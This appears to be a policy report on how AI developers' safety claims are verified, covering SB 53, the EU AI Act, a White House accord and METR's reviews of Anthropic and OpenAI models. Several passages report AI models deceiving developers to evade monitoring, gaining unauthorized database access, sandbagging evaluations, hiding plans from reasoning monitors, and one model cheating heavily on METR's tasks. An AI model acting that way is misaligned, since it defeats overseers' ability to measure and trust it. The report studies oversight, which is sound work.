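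That reason may come from an employee who knows, for example, about a failed test that the system card omits. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the committee's analysis, contractors lost this protection during the negotiations.

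An incident could also prompt an investigation, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Deception counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Ziosi and her co-authors note that models have gained unauthorized access to external databases. If a similar breach injured nobody and involved no such deception, the developer would probably not have to report it.

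According to the Carnegie report, California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report also lists questions for the officials who implement the law, including how detailed a framework should be and how to sort through incident reports. Some of the report's contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well, but a few now have a stake in how those questions are answered.

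The state would need the right to see the evidence behind a published summary, staff or contractors able to judge it, and criteria that the companies didn't write. No accepted criteria exist yet for thresholds such as CB-2. Whether the law covers a company also depends on how much computing power it used, which outsiders can't easily see. The legislature seems to have anticipated this, since it told the Department of Technology to consider, when proposing changes to the definitions, whether outsiders could verify who meets them.

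Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that seven AI governance instruments presuppose with the access that independent testers normally get. They put SB 53 in their worst category because testers can't currently get the access they would need to check its claims about catastrophic risk. They rated the EU's rules for the most capable models higher because special access arrangements could close part of the gap. These ratings depend on how they read each text and what access they considered normal, but nothing in SB 53 itself would give testers more access.

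### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and her co-authors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025. The version the legislature passed that June carried penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million and brought the rest of the law much closer to California's.

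New York's law differs from California's in two ways that matter for verification. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, so investigators can start while the evidence is fresh. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. The department has long supervised banks and insurers, experience that a prosecutor who acts only on complaints may lack. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody yet knows how closely the office will examine companies' submissions.

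### The European Union's two routes

The EU AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and exam grading. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider can do this in two main ways.

Under internal control, the provider does all the checking. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. In ISO/IEC's terms this is all first-party work, although a buyer may mistake the mark for official approval.

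The second route goes through a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to assess products. The body audits the quality system, examines the documentation and can require more tests. It can also refuse a certificate, which makes its work verification in the sense used here. The Act requires this route for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, unless the provider has followed official technical standards that cover the requirements. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the assessment that the law already requires for that product, which often involves a notified body. For the other listed uses, including hiring and credit, internal control is enough.

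A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task within a listed use. The provider must document that decision and show it to the authorities if they ask. This assertion is important because a wrong one exempts the system from nearly all the other checks.

Some of the requirements would also be hard for a notified body to test. The Act requires the people overseeing a system to be able to interpret its output correctly, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that lawmakers set no measure of how accurate an interpretation has to be. A provider might satisfy a lenient reading of the rule with a heat map of the words that supposedly influenced a decision, even if the map misrepresented how the model reached that decision. Seth and Sankarapu prefer Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed testing scheme that links each principle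 to specific tests and questions, though it also can't determine whether a model has hidden goals.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Before these duties apply, a supplier that says its hiring tool "meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements" is describing its preparation for them.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell. Developers of the most capable ones must test them for large-scale ("systemic") risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Most leading American developers signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other means.

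Under the Code, a company must have qualified, independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risk, in addition to its own testing. It can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early, including through a public call, and found no qualified evaluator. Unlike SB 53, the Code makes outside testing the default, but the company itself makes the safety comparison that can exempt it. It must send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so officials can at least see when it has used an exception.

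The AI Office can go further than any American regulator in the table. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can do this before any accident and without first proving that the developer lied. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer for withholding information or supplying false information. The maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in yearly turnover is 3% of that turnover, or €300 million. These powers are discretionary, so a document that a developer files with the AI Office remains an assertion until someone there examines it.

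### The White House accord

The American federal government relies on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On September 29 senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with him.

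*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

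The text gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published some dates on December 3, after its AI task force met with the companies. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

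On this schedule, an auditor could be in place a month before the standards for the controls it is supposed to assess. The company also writes those standards, and it could meet every published deadline before the auditor has tested any controls. Up to six companies will soon be able to say truthfully that they have hired an independent auditor, but that statement will not show what any of the auditors found.

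Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but she describes the gap accurately. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) regards the accord as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but concedes that it leaves questions unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

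The FRONTIER Act, a stricter, bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their work, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behavior by themselves. The accord lacks three things Bogen said they also need: measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and rules that force companies to fix the problems testers find.

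The accord could still have legal consequences in California, where SB 53 bans false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A large developer would probably break that law if it announced that an auditor had found its controls effective when the auditor had not.

### A mandatory audit in operation

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an AI tool to score or screen job candidates must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects candidates, or how highly it scores them, across sexes and racial groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates before using the tool on them. As written, the law is stricter than SB 53 because someone other than the company must produce the central evidence.

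For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and the required notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so the researchers call the result "null compliance" instead of non-compliance. An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

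The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but candidates rejected by an algorithm often don't know that one was used. Those who tried to complain may not have got through, since 75% of the auditors' calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right department.

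Local Law 144 therefore failed at two points, regardless of how good the audits were. Companies decided whether they needed an audit, and the regulator rarely checked their decisions. SB 53's test of computing power and revenue leaves less to a company's judgment than Local Law 144's phrase "substantially assists". But California also relies heavily on complaints and companies' own reports, and outsiders can see even less of the systems involved.

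### Liability for false statements

The threat of a lawsuit can make a false statement risky even when nobody checks it in advance. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its statements about safety. The states have yet to prove their allegations. If the suits reach the stage where each side must hand over documents, the states may see test results and internal messages that readers of a system card could not have demanded.

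Many state consumer protection laws ban deceptive statements without requiring proof that the company meant to deceive. But under SB 53, a developer can defend a statement as reasonable and made in good faith, so internal messages would be crucial evidence. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If a company received such warnings and then told the public that its safeguards were sound, it would have a harder time arguing that the statement was reasonable.

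Securities law may set the strictest standard. Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus for selling shares to the public. Investors who buy shares under a registration statement containing a material falsehood can generally sue the company without proving that it knew the statement was false. A safety claim may therefore carry more legal risk in a prospectus than in a system card, and readers have some reason to wonder why a confident claim appears only in the system card.

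The earlier arithmetic shows how liability could add weight to an unchecked statement. There, 90% of the companies that lacked a safety property claimed it anyway, and the claim raised a reader's confidence only from 70% to 72%. Suppose that fear of lawsuits cut the 90% to 50%, while honest companies went on as before. The confidence would become

693 / (693 + 150) ≈ 0.82

This is a real improvement, though well short of the 92% that a decent test provided. The improvement also depends on companies expecting to be caught. With a 5% chance of being caught, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of only $50,000.

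Liability has other weaknesses as a check. It takes effect after the release, when the harm may already have happened, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay. It is also easier to enforce against precise statements than vague ones, because a court can establish whether a test took place but will struggle to decide whether safeguards were "strong". A cautious lawyer may therefore remove the specific details that would let outsiders check the claim.

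### When self-declaration is good enough

Despite these problems, there are good arguments for letting companies declare compliance themselves. Developers release new models every few months, so an outside approval that took six months would often arrive after the developer had replaced the model. Developers also know their systems better than any regulator does. Qualified outsiders are scarce, as California's lawmakers recognized when they proposed waiting until 2030 for audits. Desai warns that smaller firms won't be able to take part if assurance costs too much. A mandatory check based on a poor test can also do harm by giving official backing to a misleading result.

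The arguments for requiring outside verification are strongest where the possible harm is greatest. The company that declares a model safe also profits from releasing it, and its expertise doesn't remove that conflict of interest. The speed of self-declaration helps mainly when mistakes are easy to correct. A developer can't recall stolen model weights, or weapon instructions a user has already received, the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty toaster. The shortage of auditors is also partly a result of the law, because few firms will train people to do audits that nobody is required to buy.

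A regulator doesn't need to check every declaration, so cost is a weaker argument against verification than it looks. Suppose a developer makes 20 factual declarations in a year, such as the dates of tests and the versions tested, and five are false. An inspector who picked four at random, and could recognize a false one from the records, would find at least one false declaration about 72% of the time. A company that knew this would have good reason to get all 20 right. Self-declaration could work well for such claims, provided that the company must keep the records and an official has the right to see them.

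Random inspection is much less useful for checking the claim that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, because there is only one such claim for each model and no log entry can show it to be false. Checking it requires someone who can examine the tests, safeguards and reasoning together, and who is free to disagree with the company. Of the rules compared here, only the EU's rules for the most capable models let a public authority send in such a person before anything has gone wrong.

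## What outside reviewers of AI developers check and what they take on trust

Most outside reviews of AI developers happen because the company agreed to them. According to Brundage and colleagues, the contracts are usually one-off, their terms are rarely public, and developers can influence when a review happens, what it covers and what the reviewer publishes. The evaluation group METR has assessed models since March 2023, mostly in partnership with their developers. It accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models. METR publishes a good deal about its methods, so readers can often tell which claims its staff tested and which they took on trust.

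### The assurance checklist

METR often tests a model through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send requests to the model on the developer's computers. This is enough to measure how well the model completes a task. But METR can't tell from API access how the developer trained the model, whether staff use a stronger setup internally, or whether the developer has altered the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR's conclusions depend on these facts, so it asks the developer to confirm them in an assurance checklist. The checklist is the closest counterpart in AI to the representation letter that managers give their auditor.

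METR first used a checklist in August 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5. An automated review of the model's reasoning had helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. This review would have been weak evidence if OpenAI had trained the model to keep such plans out of its reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to the checklist increased METR's confidence that the capability scores and monitoring results were not misleading. Readers couldn't judge the answers for themselves. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote in an online comment that the published evaluation left out details and specific wording of the checklist, but that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

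The text of a similar checklist became public that October, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For each assumption, the developer says whether it can confirm it and briefly explains why. The main ones are:

| What the developer is asked to confirm | What could go wrong if it isn't true |
|---|---|
| No training quietly reduced an ability that the developer's danger thresholds cover | A low score could reflect that training, not a real limit |
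| METR knows about any surprising innovation that makes the model much more capable | The company could be using a stronger system than the one METR assessed |
| The model does little computation between the words it writes | It could plan something without leaving any text to read |
| The developer didn't reward or punish the model for how its reasoning read | The reasoning could look innocent because training made it look that way |
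| The developer never saw the model underperform on purpose during training, and its monitoring should have caught this | Test results could understate the model's abilities |
| METR's access is good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company | METR could mistake poor access for a weak model |
| METR has received everything else that researchers would consider essential | The evidence could be accurate but incomplete |

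A calculation with invented figures shows how much can depend on one answer. Suppose METR reads a model's reasoning and finds no sign of deliberate underperformance. A model that was underperforming on purpose would give itself away 80% of the time if the developer had left its reasoning alone, but only 5% of the time if training had taught it to hide such thoughts. An honest model always looks clean. A clean result is then 5 times as likely from an honest model as from a deceptive one in the first case (1 / 0.20), but only 1.05 times as likely in the second (1 / 0.95). If METR gives the developer's answer an 80% chance of being right, the ratio is

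1 / (0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 2.9

Moderate doubt about a single answer has cut the ratio from 5 to 2.9, although the test itself hasn't changed.

The last row of the table serves the same purpose as management's confirmation that the auditor has seen all the records. Several assumptions also cover only what the developer knows, much as managers sign to the best of their knowledge and belief. But an auditor wants the letter dated close to the final report, whereas METR sent its checklist to Anthropic near the start of the review. Early answers can go out of date, but they leave time for questions. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

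### The review of Anthropic's pilot risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report on October 28, 2025, with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR's task was to criticize Anthropic's argument, so it didn't build a separate case.

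The official review began on August 20, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a full draft and showed it the proposed redactions. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and read a draft of the internal review. Anthropic also let the team ask Apollo Research what Apollo had observed in an early version of Claude Opus 4. After reading Anthropic's answers to the checklist, METR asked for more detail on five subjects.

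One issue was training pressure on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing about it. Anthropic first said that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that it may not have been. Anthropic revised parts of the risk report and later published information about the problem in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

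METR's follow-up question worked as a check, because it led Anthropic to correct an answer that may have been wrong. But Anthropic did the investigating, and METR had no measurement of its own. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, and Anthropic reported the correction even though it weakened the company's case. The episode is still a reason to be cautious about the answers that nobody followed up, since those may also have been honest mistakes.

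The correction also mattered to METR's assessment. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simple reasoning about bad goals might never appear in writing, especially after training pressure of this kind. It added that Anthropic might be overconfident about what its tests had ruled out. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

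METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, so that it could compare those answers with what individual employees believed. Anthropic invited volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished its review, and that employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the answers.

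One interview is a weak test. If 30% of knowledgeable staff would recognize an answer as false, a single interview would miss the falsehood 70% of the time, and five would miss it about 17% of the time. Interviews are also better at exposing lies than shared mistakes. An employee who believed the training pressure was negligible would have confirmed Anthropic's original answer.

METR was least able to check Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, the computation a model's performance would have required if algorithms had stayed the same. The estimates helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. Anthropic explained its method and later supplied further details, but METR could not directly verify the figures and had to rely on Anthropic for them. Anthropic also kept them out of the public report, so readers had to rely on METR's assessment. METR said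 that these estimates and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

METR had much firmer evidence about the redactions, because it could compare the full report with the public one. It confirmed that the cuts were fairly small, that Anthropic had marked each one in the text, and that they fitted Anthropic's stated reasons of preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets. When METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, it received only a statement that Anthropic knew of no reports of the company breaking its safety policy on sabotage risks.

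Anthropic revised the document under review in response to METR's comments. An earlier version of those comments contained 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version contained 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new, because Anthropic had addressed many of the others. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, but it made no changes to the text.

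METR published its questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers or say which assumptions the company had confirmed. Managers' letters to their auditors are usually private too, but public standards like ISA 580 specify what the auditor must do when a core confirmation is missing. No such standard binds METR, so readers had to trust that it drew the right conclusion from answers they couldn't see.

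### Reviews and evaluations in 2026

METR's access varied widely over the following year, as did the companies' power over what it published.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Anthropic's February report, section on automated research | Unpublished supplement, survey questions and correspondence | Veto and redaction |
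| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Review and approval |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's August report, section on misaligned models | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's August report, section on automated research, and how far AI speeds up its research | The private report and extensive other non-public data | Redaction, which METR may disclose |

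A review is also tied to a particular version of a document, so a reader who relies on it needs to know which version the reviewer read. In March, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the report dated February 11, and the other covered a revision that Anthropic sent on March 3 and was expected to publish.

The May review was the most critical of Anthropic's evidence. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR judged that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

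The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought it nearly impossible had to give the same answer as someone who put the chance at 45%. The survey's title and wording may also have nudged people toward a reassuring answer. METR had further reason to doubt such surveys because experienced programmers in its own 2025 trial had taken 19% longer with AI tools while believing the tools made them faster.

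Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had originally given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Anthropic disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

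METR could find this mistake because it could ask Anthropic how it had counted the answers, which a reader of the public report could not do. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it had to take Anthropic's account of them on trust. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard for a reassuring answer.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated research in a dangerous field. METR therefore reached different verdicts on Anthropic's conclusion and on the evidence for it. A company that quoted only the verdict on the conclusion would be quoting accurately, but it would omit the assessment of the evidence, which was the reason for the review.

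METR again published two versions of its review. The updated one omits the criticism about the miscounted answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR recommends the original version, which describes Anthropic's report as METR received it. It promised another update if the corrected report differed in ways that affected its opinion.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, the public would have noticed and could have drawn its own conclusions. Such disclosure is a useful safeguard for reviewers who can't yet obtain the right to publish.

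METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, also from May, covered four companies and used a questionnaire with a similar purpose to the checklist. METR also began to test some safeguards from inside companies. According to METR (2026) and the entries in METR's *Updates*, outside testers spent weeks at Anthropic and later at OpenAI, and found gaps in each company's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Such tests can reveal problems that a questionnaire can't, because staff may sincerely overstate how well a safeguard works.

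For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the main claims in that questionnaire. METR also received the finished model, a version without its usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. It then tried to estimate how long a task the model could complete half of the time, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

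- about 11 hours if each attempt to cheat counted as a failure;
- about 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if the attempts counted as successes.

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, relying on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The results of METR's own tests were too uncertain to establish this conclusion, though a reader might assume that they had.

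METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report, and that the company had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR understood informally that the approval was only about confidentiality, and changed none of its conclusions. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

The October review drew on fewer sources. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Reviewers in that position can find a weak argument or a contradiction, but they can't compare a statement with the records behind it. Anthropic had a veto and the power to redact, but used neither.

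### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun a different arrangement, giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company also cited its promise under the White House accord to use outside auditors or evaluators. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors, so outsiders would examine the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

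Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

The checklist requires METR to know what to ask, a problem that employee-like access could solve. In the pilot review, Anthropic looked into training pressure only after METR asked for details. Someone with access to internal tools can look for such evidence directly and may find things METR would not have asked about. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, cautioned that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests, as EconoTimes reported. Her warning is fair because an outsider's impression of internal records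 can be as hard for others to check as the company's own account.

METR published two documents on November 5 from what it called a high-access assessment of Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's own safety thresholds, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had no power to stop METR from publishing this disagreement.

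The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what the new terms still allow a company to withhold. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

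*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one comparison that became public anyway. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

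The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the omissions. For most of the remaining evidence, readers of the November assessment now trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR doesn't profit from the models, but the public still can't examine the basis for the conclusion.

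### The four AI Assurance Levels

The four levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in a January 2026 paper show how much a reviewer has taken on trust, with higher levels meaning less trust. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe, since a thorough audit could conclude that it is dangerous. Three METR employees are among the paper's many authors.

The conclusions in this table are invented examples.

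| Level | Reliance on the company's statements | Access and scope | Example of a conclusion | What it can't detect or rule out | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy | Limited non-public information, mainly about one system | "This version scored below the threshold, assuming the developer's answers are correct" | Probably deliberate deception, and problems elsewhere in the company | The best current practice |
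| AAL-2 | Lighter | More non-public information, with a broader look at the company | "The records we examined agree with the company's account of its testing" | Probably deliberate deception | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions taken for granted | The relevant systems, processes and risks across the company | "We searched for signs that the company misled us and found none" | Some important deception could remain | Not yet feasible |
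| AAL-4 | The least | The same breadth, with the most rigorous checks | "The company did not deceive us about anything important" | Errors that neither the company nor the auditor recognizes | Not yet feasible |

Deeper access can include interviews with the company's staff and records of how it uses its computing power. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, to protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could also summarize information that the company can't share directly.

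By these descriptions, METR's pilot review and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol are close to AAL-1, because both concerned particular models and depended heavily on company answers. The November assessment is closer to AAL-2, because METR saw far more non-public evidence and examined a question about the company as a whole. But it covered only one type of risk, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also examine misuse, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. The near-term goal was therefore partly achieved at one leading developer within ten months.

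METR's reviews don't show that the two higher levels have become feasible. The miscounted survey answer and the mistake about training pressure were both discovered because Anthropic supplied the information. To rule out deception, an auditor would need methods that work even if the company hides or falsifies its records. Six people with employee-like access are harder to deceive than a reviewer who reads a report, but a company could still hide a project from them, as companies sometimes do from their own staff.

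Brundage and colleagues also want a finding to lapse when one of its assumptions stops being true. The assurance checklist could supply many of those assumptions. For example, if METR assumed that a developer didn't penalize a model for its reasoning, and the developer later starts doing so, METR's earlier conclusion should no longer apply to the retrained model. This would work only if the developer had to report such changes. If the checklist answers were also public, readers could see when a conclusion had expired.

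A narrower kind of review avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers at GovAI, a research group on AI governance, have proposed that independent reviewers check whether a developer is following its own safety framework. A reviewer might check whether the company ran every test it had promised to run before a release, and whether the right person approved the result, without having to decide whether the model is safe. The reviewer could often answer such questions confidently from test logs and meeting records, without new technical methods.

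A developer could still pass such a review by keeping vague promises or by running a poor test exactly as promised. Compliance reviews are therefore most valuable when a framework contains precise promises, especially in California, where breaking those promises is now illegal.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

A thorough review does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. In 211 cases, testers found a problem with an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

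Of these findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case led to binding action.

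The figure of 25 is better read as a lower limit on how often companies acted, because a developer may fix a flaw without announcing it, sometimes to avoid helping attackers, or may have found the same flaw before the outsider did. The figures therefore don't show that companies ignored 86% of the serious problems. Anthropic's revisions to its pilot report might not be counted either, since they corrected an argument rather than adding a safeguard. For most of these findings, though, a customer can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw without announcing it or didn't fix it.

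The Belfer Center's researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs could make companies respond more consistently. Some of this would not require a new law. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for the gpt-oss models together with OpenAI's follow-up, according to METR's list of its work. If developers published their follow-up to every serious finding in this way, outsiders could at least see which problems the company said it had fixed, and a reviewer could test whether the repairs worked.

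## Who chooses, pays and rechecks the verifier

AI developers mostly choose their own outside reviewers, much as industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that measured how badly this arrangement distorted the audit results in Gujarat. In the experiment, some of the plants lost that choice and engineers began to recheck the auditors' readings.

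### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Under the old system, a plant hired an audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water, and report the readings to the state regulator. The rules already required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

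These safeguards achieved little, because plants could shop for a lenient auditor and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements for what they were paid. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement.

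The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers, working with the regulator, randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and remeasured a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
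- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the rechecks earned more.

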